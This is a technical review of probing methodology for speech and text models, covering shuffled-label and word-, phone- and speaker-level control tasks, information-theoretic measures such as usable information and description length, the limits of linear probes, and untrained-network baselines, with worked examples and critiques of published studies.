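### Controls in published speech studies

Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, ran a shuffled-label control throughout Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that processes audio in 40-millisecond slices without a separate speech encoder. Using the TIMIT speech corpus, they trained linear probes for nine properties on the decoder's input and the output of each of its 48 layers. For each task, they used the same sample of at most 80,000 frames and the same five cross-validation folds at every layer and for the control, so differences between layers cannot come from different test examples.

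Rahul and colleagues could have calculated most of their control scores in advance. They measured classification by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into an F1 score for each class and averages those scores. If a probe has learned only how common each class is and guesses in those proportions, its F1 for each class equals that class's share of the data. The average over K classes is then 1/K, or 0.50 for voicing and 0.018 for the 57 phones, close to the control scores of 0.50 and about 0.016.

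For pitch, Rahul and colleagues used R². Fitting 3,840 weights to 64,000 random targets by least squares should give about −3,840 / (64,000 − 3,840), or −0.06, which matches the control's score. This match is evidence that the procedure was sound, but it provides almost no information about Gemma. In some deeper layers the regression controls scored much lower, a fault that a majority baseline would not have revealed. Rahul and colleagues attribute the lower scores to sensitivity to the folds or the numerical fitting, and they put little weight on isolated regression results in those layers.

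The 1/K rule also reduces the margin in their result for TIMIT's eight dialect regions. The best probe had a macro-F1 of 0.25 and the majority baseline 0.035, a margin of 0.217. The baseline is that low because always predicting one region scores poorly on macro-F1. Guessing regions in proportion to their frequency would score 0.125, so the margin over chance is closer to 0.127.

Speaker-disjoint folds do more than the shuffled labels to rule out memorisation. Rahul and colleagues used these folds, in which no speaker appears in both training and test data, for every task except speaker identification. In that task, a probe at the best layer, trained on other sentences by the same 462 people, identified the right speaker 99.7 per cent of the time. If the dialect task had also shared speakers between training and test data, its probe could have recalled the region of almost everyone in the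 test set. The weak dialect score of 0.25 is therefore better evidence about dialect than a near-perfect score from shared speakers would have been.

Probes for word onsets also need a control, because a new word usually begins with a new phone and the probe might only be detecting that the sound has changed. Rahul and colleagues therefore trained a probe to separate word onsets from phone changes inside a word, leaving out the edges of utterances and transitions into silence. It reached 0.85, against 0.48 for shuffled labels. This rules out a probe that responds equally to every phone change, but the probe may still have learned which phones tend to begin words. English words often begin with "h", for example, but never with the "ng" of "sing". Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that stress, duration and short pauses could also help.

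Their check on frames that straddle two phones is weaker. They repeated the phone probe using only frames in which one phone took up at least 80 per cent of the duration. The scores were almost the same (0.646 against 0.649 with all frames), but 68.5 per cent of the frames in the full set already met that threshold. Rahul and colleagues note that a stronger test would train a probe on the straddling frames alone.

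Earlier speech studies also called probes selective without measuring selectivity as Hewitt and Liang define it. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, probed four speech models for phonemes and words in 27 spoken stories. They never divided a story between training and test data, and they compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the most frequent class. For a probe that predicted word embeddings from HuBERT, they used two other baselines, random vectors and embeddings shuffled between words. Because the probe beat these baselines at every layer, Vaidya and colleagues inferred that the probes were highly selective.

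Beating the most-frequent-class baseline is not enough to support that inference, because a probe that had memorised common words would also beat it. The shuffled embeddings are closer to a control task, and would be one if every occurrence of a word received the same wrong embedding and a new probe were trained on the result. It is unclear from the short description whether either condition was met.

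In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023) reported selectivity for four networks. They gave each utterance a random label, which amounts to shuffling the labels because no utterance recurs. On five Arabic dialects, one network's accuracy was 55.6 per cent and its selectivity was 36.7 points, so its accuracy on the control task was 18.9 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance.

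Some of their other figures are hard to explain. For the speaker's gender, which has two classes, another network had an accuracy of 98.1 per cent and a selectivity of 72.5. The control must then have scored 25.6 per cent, where random guessing gives 50. Reversing the control probe's answers would make it right about three times out of four, so something in the calculation of this control probably went wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues took the high selectivities as evidence against memorisation, but they should have suspected an error in any selectivity above about 48 in this task.

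English and colleagues kept the labels for voicing, nasality and frication but replaced the hidden states with random values from the same ranges. They trained 39 new probes on these values, and the probes scored close to chance, so the labels alone do not explain a good score. This control does not test what the probes could memorise from real hidden states, because the random values contain no information about the phone or speaker.

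Six searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no speech study that assigns a fixed random label to each word, phone or speaker. Some may exist, but the design is clearly rare. The closest study is *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (2023), which examines aspiration, the puff of air after the "p" in "pin". It also tested probes on distinctions with no basis in phonology, after reducing the hidden states to at most 16 dimensions. The probes did poorly on these, so they could not learn just any grouping of sounds.

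### Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can design a control task for speech using Hewitt and Liang's method once they have decided which unit the probe might memorise. Alternatively, they can include each such unit in only the training data or only the test data, so that memorising it does not improve test accuracy.

| Property to decode | What the probe could memorise | Control task | Split that removes the shortcut |
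|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Words | One random tag per word | No word on both sides |
| Voicing, nasality | Phones | One random value per phone | No phone on both sides |
| Accent, gender | Speakers | One random class per speaker | No speaker on both sides |
| Microphone, line quality | Recordings | One random class per recording | No recording on both sides |

The word-level control needs only a transcript with timings. Probes on speech models can memorise labels by word, because the models' representations make words identifiable. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that linear probes identified words with somewhat more than 90 per cent accuracy in the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The probes performed poorly at the last convolutional layer, so a word-level control would score low there for reasons unrelated to the probe. As with ELMo, the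 control works best for comparing probes on the same layer.

*What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024) decoded parts of speech from a French speech model, using a random split and, for comparison, a copy of the network with random weights. Neither shows how much a probe could gain by learning each word's usual tag, so a control task would be a natural addition.

Speaker-disjoint data can still need a word-level control. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) studied a feature of African American English in which "test" may sound like "tes". It used MLP probes with 200 hidden units and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. If speakers reduce some words much more often than others, such a probe could predict reduction partly from the word. Training it on labels assigned randomly to each word, "reduced" or "full",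 would measure how well it can predict labels this way. Separating both words and speakers between training and test data would be stricter but would quickly shrink the usable data. Separating speakers alone already made the test folds uneven, at roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the examples instead of 25.

A phone-level control matters most when the labels are derived from phones. English and colleagues labeled voicing this way, counting every frame of "z" as voiced and every frame of "s" as unvoiced. A probe could therefore succeed by identifying the phone and looking up its voicing label. A linear probe can do this too, because with 768 numbers per hidden state it can divide the average vectors of 57 phones into almost any two groups, though individual frames scatter around those averages.

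The control would assign "voiced" and "unvoiced" to phones at random, keeping the number in each group. With so few phones, one random assignment may resemble real voicing by chance, so a researcher should repeat the process perhaps a hundred times. If real voicing is no easier to decode than these arbitrary groups, the probe has shown only that phones are distinguishable. A phone-disjoint split is a stricter test because it uses different phones for training and testing. For example, a probe trained to distinguish "b", "d" and "g" from "p", "t" and "k" would have to classify "z" as voiced and "s" as unvoiced.

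Training and test sets should also be separated by recording. For their channel task, Chowdhury and colleagues cut telephone calls into segments and split randomly chosen segments 60/40 between training and test sets. Segments from the same call could therefore appear in both sets, and a probe could identify the channel by recognising a caller or a background hum from training. For speaker identity, a speaker-disjoint split is impossible because the probe can only name speakers in its training set. Using different recording sessions for training and testing at least prevents the probe from identifying speakers by the room they were recorded in.

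### An accent probe with shared and separate speakers

Suppose a researcher has 50 recordings from each of 40 people, 20 with Scottish accents and 20 with Irish accents, and wants to know whether a recogniser's hidden states contain information about accent. For the speaker-level control, the researcher tosses a coin for each person and labels all 50 of that person's recordings "Scottish" or "Irish" accordingly. The accuracies below are invented.

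| Labels | Speakers shared | Speakers kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Real accents | 96% | 70% |
| Shuffled across recordings | 50% | 50% |
| One random accent per speaker | 94% | 50% on average |

When the training and test sets share speakers, each speaker has 40 recordings in the training set and 10 in the test set. The accent probe scores 46 points above the shuffled-label control but only 2 points above the speaker-level control, which assigns each speaker an arbitrary accent. The probe could therefore have reached nearly the same score by learning a label for each voice, without detecting accent. The hidden states may still encode accent, but this experiment is poor evidence for it.

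For the other column, the researcher divides the 40 speakers into five groups of eight, with four of each accent, and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four groups. Accuracy falls to 70 per cent. The speaker-level control falls to chance whatever the probe's capacity, because the test speakers' random labels never appeared in training. Subtracting the control no longer measures memorisation, because memorising the training speakers doesn't help the probe with new ones. The 20 points above chance come from something that carries over to new voices, although it could be a trait other than accent that differs between the two accent groups.

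The speaker-level control is still useful here because it shows how high the score could rise by chance. If the probe gives every recording of a voice the same label, 70 per cent means it classified 28 of the 40 speakers correctly. Labels assigned by coin toss would produce a score at least that high about once in 120 draws. With only one test group of eight speakers, the probe would get six or more right by chance about one time in seven. Shuffling labels across recordings obscures this risk because it treats the 2,000 recordings as independent. The shuffled scores would typically stay within a point or two of 50 per cent, so even a lucky result on a few speakers would look like overwhelming evidence.

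## Information theory and the choice of probe

Control tasks favour probes that are bad at memorising, which are usually small. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. Each policy makes sense for measuring a different quantity. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, defines these quantities and gives them a common unit, the bit.

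### From a probe's loss to information

The entropy of a property measures how uncertain it is to someone who has not seen the hidden states. If T is the property and p(t) is the probability of each value t, then

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a property that never varies has an entropy of 0. The ten-frame voicing example, with six voiced frames and four unvoiced ones, has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the hidden state R. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

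I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Calculating H(T | R) requires the true probability of each label given each hidden state, and these probabilities are unknown. A probe estimates them, and we write its estimates as q. The probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), is the average of −log₂ q for the correct labels, and training usually minimises this quantity. In the voicing example, frames 1 and 6 are both voiced. The probe assigned frame 1 a probability of 0.88 of being voiced, so −log₂ q is 0.18 bits. It assigned frame 6 a probability of only 0.27, so −log₂ q is 1.89 bits. The average over the ten frames is 0.58 bits.

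Cross-entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that really remains and the probe's own error:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over hidden states, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(T | R), and therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For the voicing probe, the right-hand side is 0.97 − 0.58 = 0.39 bits. Ten frames are far too few for a reliable estimate. The inequality applies to the average over all possible frames, and a probe can by luck do better than its average on a small test set.

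### The argument for the most accurate probe

When a probe predicts more accurate probabilities, its cross-entropy falls and the lower bound on mutual information rises. With enough test data, the bound cannot exceed the true mutual information, so the best probe gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is no reason to prefer a simple probe. For each measurement, they trained 50 MLP probes with different random settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

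The argument also changes how to interpret memorisation. Suppose a probe recognises each word and recalls its usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang would attribute part of its success to the probe. In terms of mutual information, however, a hidden state that identifies the word does contain information about its part of speech, because the word predicts it. Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between a probe that learns the task and a hidden state that encodes the property. They also questioned why memorisation should be penalised, since learning a language includes learning its vocabulary.

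In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same terms:

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

They argued that a low cross-entropy can come either from high mutual information or from a small KL term, which means that the probe has learned the task well. This can explain differences between scores. If one layer has a lower cross-entropy than another, it may contain more information, or the probe may have fitted it better. But a small KL term cannot produce a low cross-entropy by itself, because if the mutual information is zero, the cross-entropy is at least H(T) however well the probe has learned.

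### What no layer can add

The data-processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Processing can lose information about T but cannot create any. A speech encoder computes its first layer from the recording and each later layer from the one below, so no layer contains more information about a phone than the waveform does. If a layer is invertible, meaning that different recordings always produce different hidden states, it contains exactly as much information as the waveform.

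Pimentel and colleagues argued that text models are invertible in this sense. There are only countably many sentences, while the vectors can vary continuously, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to produce the same vectors. BERT, the 2018 language model they studied, would then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original text. Whisper's spectrogram discards some detail of the waveform, so the model is not invertible from end to end, but whatever information about phones the spectrogram retains could survive in every layer above it.

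The inequality applies to a whole layer, but most speech probes receive a single frame. Because each layer mixes information across frames, one frame's vector can contain more information about its phone in layer 10 than in layer 2, where the extra information was in neighbouring frames. A frame-level phone probe may therefore improve with depth both because information moves between frames and because it becomes easier to extract.

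A perfect probe of whole layers would make most comparisons between layers pointless, because it would score the same on every invertible layer. The score would describe the relation between speech and phones rather than anything the recogniser had done. Hewitt and colleagues illustrated the problem with a system that gives every possible sentence a unique integer. These integers have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors, but they are useless in practice.

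Pimentel and colleagues concluded that searching for syntax in hidden states makes little sense if the aim is to measure mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. The second conclusion better fits how researchers use probes. When a recogniser produces good transcripts, researchers rarely doubt that its encoder contains information about phones. They use probes to find out how hard that information is to extract from a given layer.

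Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not offer one. They pointed out that the number of layers in a probe is a poor substitute, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if the layer is wide enough.

### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues did propose a way to put an estimate of mutual information into context. Their control function c replaces each hidden state with something simpler, such as a fixed vector for the word at that position. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

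G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They measured this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. One control used fastText, which gives every word a fixed vector learned from text, and the other used one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. The second task in the table is to name the grammatical relation between a word and its head. All figures are in bits.

| Task | Language | Entropy H(T) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot | Gain over fastText |
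|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Relation to head | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Relation to head | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

On part of speech, BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8 per cent of the entropy. On grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language but never above 12.2 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that the part of speech of most words is nearly unambiguous, which makes part of speech a poor test of how a model uses context.

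The negative gains cannot be true differences in mutual information. BERT's hidden state identifies the word, so it contains everything the word's fastText vector does. If 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain with fastText in Turkish, at most 0.23 can remain with BERT, so the best of 50 BERT probes overestimated the uncertainty by at least 0.13 bits. The gain is the difference between two estimates that are both too high by unknown amounts, so it can err in either direction and does not bound the true gain.

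The two controls disagree for a similar reason. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word, so they should have the same mutual information with the label, yet in Turkish they leave 0.23 and 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the label, respectively. A probe given one-hot vectors cannot generalise from words in its training data to new ones. Even these large, carefully selected probes measured how easily the information could be learned from a limited dataset.

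### Are control functions and control tasks equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz compared the gain with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and found that, as estimates of information, the two measures have errors of the same form. Each error is the difference between how far a probe falls short on the real task and how far it falls short on the control, though selectivity's error also includes a constant. They concluded that it makes no difference whether researchers randomise the labels or the hidden states.

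The result holds under three conditions. First, selectivity is calculated from cross-entropy, whereas Hewitt and Liang calculated it from accuracy. Second, the probes for both criteria have the same settings, so that they fit the real task equally well. Third, the randomisation is complete, meaning that the control labels are independent of the hidden states and the output of the control function is independent of the real labels.

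Neither original design meets the last condition. Hewitt and Liang gave each word type a fixed label, and because words can be identified from hidden states, a linear probe got 71 per cent of the control labels right. With independent labels, it could only have guessed. FastText vectors are also far from random, since in English they reduce uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.39. The full proof therefore applies better to shuffled labels and scrambled hidden states than to the controls the two groups proposed.

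The experiments are also less convincing than their description. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by both criteria. They reported high agreement, but the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They considered this high because selectivity calculated from accuracy correlated no better with selectivity calculated from cross-entropy. That comparison suggests all these rankings are noisy. The criteria did agree on some broad trends. Without weight decay, for example, both favoured an MLP with one hidden layer of roughly 40 units over linear probes and much larger MLPs.

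### Counting effort as description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a direct measure of how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. They imagine that Alice has a dataset of hidden states with their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it predicts the labels well, Alice needs to send few bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability q takes only −log₂ q bits. But Bob has no trained probe at first, so the total must include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

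In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its design, its starting weights and the training procedure. She sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

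L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on all blocks up to i. Voita and Titov made the first block 0.1 per cent of the data, and each further block roughly doubled the total sent.

Suppose Alice has to send voicing labels for 80 frames in four blocks. For comparison, she also sends control labels, with "voiced" or "unvoiced" assigned to each phone at random. The probabilities in this table are invented, and for simplicity the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

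| Frames | Code | Real labels: probability | Bits | Control labels: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Uniform | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | Probe trained on 1–10 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | Probe trained on 1–20 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | Probe trained on 1–40 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Total | | | 29.9 | | 40.8 |

A uniform code would take 80 bits for either set of labels. By the last block the two probes perform equally well, so final performance alone would show no difference between them. The control labels still take 10.9 more bits to encode, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

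Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights. She sends them only as precisely as the task requires, and training removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save in encoding the labels. The two codes gave similar rankings of layers and tasks.

They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using the two-layer MLP that had shown low selectivity on ELMo. Layer 0 is the context-free word vector. The code lengths below are in kilobits and are for the online code. A uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits.

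| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Code length, real task | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags than on real ones, but the arbitrary tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. On the higher layers, they took five to six times as many. With the variational code, the probe also ended up larger for arbitrary tags. Each of its two hidden layers started with 1,000 units. After training on layer 1 of the model, 55 and 35 units remained for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for arbitrary tags.

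Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe designs on layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one in eight, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 are so close that a different random seed could reverse their order, but description length was clearly shorter for layer 1.

With 950,000 training examples, a large MLP can learn arbitrary tags slightly better than real ones from the context-free vectors of layer 0. Voita and Titov describe accuracy as wrong here and description length as right, which assumes that the real task should score higher. But the accuracy correctly measures what the probe can learn. Description length also takes into account the effort needed to learn it, which is closer to what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know, and it doesn't require searching for a selective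 probe.

With an online code, Alice and Bob still have to choose a type of probe, and the number of bits needed to encode the early blocks depends on how well that probe learns from few examples. The total code length also grows with the number of labels, so a length of 96 kilobits means little except in comparison with another on the same dataset.

### The information that a given kind of probe can use

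Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information itself. They begin with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(T | R) = min over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(T | R)

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction from the loss without any hidden state:

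I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V includes every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V consists of linear regressions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The pitch scores that Rahul and colleagues reported for Gemma are therefore also estimates of usable information, in different units.

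Suppose a layer holds two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a probe has to predict whether they have the same sign. The numbers determine the answer, so the mutual information between the layer and the answer is 1 bit. A small MLP can use all of it, but the usable information for linear probes is zero because no weighted sum of the numbers gets the average loss below 1 bit. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and keeps the product, a linear probe can extract the answer from it. The usable information for linear probes then rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

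Usable information can thus increase with processing, which violates the data-processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage. They give the example of decryption, which adds no Shannon information to an intercepted message but makes it far more useful to a reader. The definition explains why Alain and Bengio's linear probes improve steadily from layer to layer of ResNet-50. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still relies on the distinction between mutual and usable information, under which a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information about it.

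Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, whose estimators work badly on vectors with hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for more flexible families of probes, so an MLP generally needs more data than a linear probe for an equally reliable estimate.

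Any probe trained to minimise cross-entropy estimates usable information for its own family of probes. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which a network encodes a property, choose it for reasons outside the theory, and then look for its best member. Limiting an MLP to ten hidden units is legitimate because it defines a smaller family. Hewitt and Liang tried to raise selectivity by cutting the training set to a hundredth of its size, but this is not a legitimate restriction because it only gives a worse estimate for the same family.

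### What hidden states add to a baseline

A common way to control for word identity is to probe the hidden states, probe a baseline B such as the word vector, and subtract the baseline result from the hidden-state result. This is misleading when the two carry different information about the property being probed. Suppose that part of speech has an entropy of 3.6 bits, that word vectors supply 3.2 of them, and that the hidden states encode only whether a word departs from its usual tag. By themselves the hidden states supply perhaps 0.1 bits, so subtraction gives 0.1 − 3.2 = −3.1 bits and makes them look worthless. Combined with the word vectors, however, they supply the remaining 0.4 bits.

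Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues applied to ELMo, measures those 0.4 bits. In the notation of usable information, it estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The gain that Pimentel and colleagues defined is also a conditional information, but only in the limit of perfect probes. A perfect probe can recover the word from the hidden state, so giving it the word vector too would change nothing. A linear probe may fail to recover the word, so its gain can differ from the conditional information.

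For part of speech, conditioning narrowed the gap between ELMo's two contextual layers. Hewitt and colleagues also tested three other properties. For a word's grammatical relation to its head, the layers scored 0.99 and 0.81 bits by subtraction and 1.00 and 0.87 bits with conditioning. Conditioning hardly changed the results for named entities and sentence sentiment. In these cases, little of the difference between layers came from how well each preserved the word vector.

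The three measures can favour different layers of the same network. For part of speech, ELMo's second layer did better on selectivity with a linear probe, while its first layer did clearly better on description length and slightly better on conditional probing. These results are compatible because the measures capture different things. Selectivity subtracts the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels from word identity, description length measures how hard the real labels are to learn, and conditional probing counts only information that the word vector does not already supply.

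For speech, the baseline could be the identity of the word or phone, or the spectrogram around the frame. Conditioning a linear probe for voicing on the spectrogram would measure how much voicing information the encoder has made linearly usable beyond what was already linearly usable in the spectrogram. The result would depend on the width of the spectrogram window, because a single column covers a much shorter stretch of sound than the one that influences an encoder frame.

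### How much labelled data

Usable information describes the best probe in a family, which a researcher could be sure of finding only with unlimited data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell made the amount of data part of the definition. Their measure is the information that a learner can extract after seeing a dataset d_N of N labelled examples:

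I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies, calculated from the learner's current beliefs and averaged over the true distribution. The measure is zero before the first example. With unlimited data, it approaches mutual information if the learner's family contains the true distribution, and usable information otherwise. With limited data it can be negative, because a learner that has seen few examples may pick up false patterns in the hidden states and predict worse than it would without them.

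When Pimentel and Cotterell probed for grammatical relations in English with little data, high-dimensional vectors from BERT and similar models gave worse predictions than label frequencies alone, while fastText vectors already helped. With the full dataset, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, supplied the most information. Random word vectors slowly approached fastText on part of speech, as they should if both contain the same information and differ only in how easy it is to learn. Pimentel had co-written the 2020 argument for mutual information, and the new measure substantially revises it by making ease of extraction, shown as a learning curve, the main result. The curves are less Bayesian than the theory because the experiments used the single best set of probe weights instead of a full distribution over possible weights.

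The number of labels a probing study needs also matters in practice, especially in speech, where marking phones by hand is expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed running a small pilot and using it to calculate how many examples are needed to reliably tell two layers or models apart. They calculated that with 65,536 training examples and 4,096-dimensional vectors, a linear probe's accuracy would almost certainly be within 3.9 points of the best possible.

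That guarantee rests on a miscount of the possible probes. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the number of values a weight can take by the number of weights, which gives 2³² × 4,097. Weights vary independently, so the correct count is (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷, and the margin of error becomes wider than 100 points. Their experiments support the method better, since in every comparison they tried, the recommended dataset was enough to detect a real difference at least 80 per cent of the time. They are also right that a selectivity has twice the margin of error of a single accuracy, because both of its scores can be off. Such margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as much data.

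### What is left of the dispute over simple probes

Much of the disagreement over simple and complex probes disappears once researchers specify the quantity they want to measure. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the most accurate probe is best for estimating mutual information. A linear probe is by definition correct for measuring what a linear function can extract, even if an MLP scores higher. Researchers who measure description length don't have to choose between a small probe and a large one in advance, because unnecessary complexity makes the code longer.

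Researchers still need to justify their choice of probe family. Linear probes are convenient and hard to overfit, but a network may encode phones or word classes nonlinearly.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use the design of Transformers to explain why linear probes work. In a language model, attention passes information between positions through linear maps, and the final scores for the next token are weighted sums of the last hidden state. Saurez et al. prove that any property such a linear step can extract must lie in the same fixed directions in every context, so a linear probe can find it. The proof covers only properties that are linearly decodable, and it does not show that a model's important properties are among them. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps that can use information in other forms.

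Saurez and colleagues show how badly a linear probe can then fail. They trained a small Transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The model was right about 95 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20 per cent accuracy. In some other runs, the numbers ended up arranged in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A researcher who had tried only a linear probe on the first model would have badly underestimated the information its output layer was using.

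A probe's accuracy can depend as much on the label the researcher chooses as on the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A piece's colour can be worked out from these labels and whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot combine the two, for the same reason that it cannot detect whether two signs match.

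Lee and colleagues also list properties with nonlinear layouts. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in an addition problem in a spiral. These layouts show that not every property has a single direction of its own, but a linear probe can still detect some properties laid out this way. A linear classifier can easily separate seven points on a circle, since a straight line can cut off each point from the other six.

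The survey also reports that mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly concern the last layer, just before the output, whereas linear probes tend to work best in the middle of the network. Nobody has yet explained why. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linear encoding to specify the model, layer, property, dataset and acceptable level of error. Their formal definition requires a linear function whose average error stays below that level, which is close to setting a threshold on usable information for linear probes.

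In speech recognisers, the component that receives the hidden states can help decide which probe to use. In a CTC model with a linear output layer, a linear probe on the encoder's last layer has the same form as that output layer. When the states feed into a Transformer adapter, as in *FastTurn*, a linear probe measures only part of what the rest of the system can extract. Reporting an MLP probe's result as well would show whether that part is small.

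## Untrained networks as a baseline

Researchers usually test whether training made a property decodable by building a copy of the network with the same architecture but random weights, training the same kind of probe on its hidden states, and comparing the scores. Probes on untrained networks often score surprisingly well.

### Why random weights preserve so much

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a square matrix R of random numbers, so that h = Rx. A random square matrix is almost certainly invertible, so every linear probe on the input, with weights w, has an exact counterpart on the hidden state:

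w · x = (wR⁻¹) · h

The numbers in h look like noise, but in principle a linear probe can extract just as much from them as from x.

Random nonlinear layers can even make a property easier to decode. In the earlier example, a linear probe cannot tell whether two numbers a and b, each +1 or −1, have the same sign. A layer with four units can make this possible by computing a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a and replacing negative results with zero. If the signs match, one of the first two units outputs 2 and the others output 0. If the signs differ, one of the last two outputs 2 and the others output 0. A linear probe can then tell the two cases apart by adding the first two outputs and subtracting the last two. In a wide layer with random weights, some units will be close enough to these four by chance. A probe that does better on a hidden layer than on the spectrogram is therefore not, by itself,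 evidence of learning.

Similar effects occur in text models. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), features from three untrained language models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where guessing would score 0.5. After training, the scores were between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained scores to similarities between input word vectors, which random projections preserve.

Engineers have long exploited this effect in reservoir computing. Shrivastava, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Echo State Speech Recognition*, describe its best-known form, the echo state network. This is a recurrent network, which processes its input in order and computes each hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state:

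h_t = tanh(W_res h_{t−1} + W_in x_t)

y_t = f(W_out h_t)

The recurrent weights W_res and input weights W_in are random and stay fixed, while training adjusts only the output weights W_out. A linear probe on an untrained recurrent network has the same structure, with the probe's weights as W_out.

An echo state network also needs its memory of old inputs to fade, which usually means keeping the largest absolute eigenvalue of W_res below 1. Roughly speaking, an input from ten frames ago has 35 per cent of its original influence if that value is 0.9 (0.9¹⁰), but only 0.1 per cent if it is 0.5. The score of an untrained network therefore depends on how the researcher draws the random weights. The natural choice is the distribution used to initialize the real network before training.

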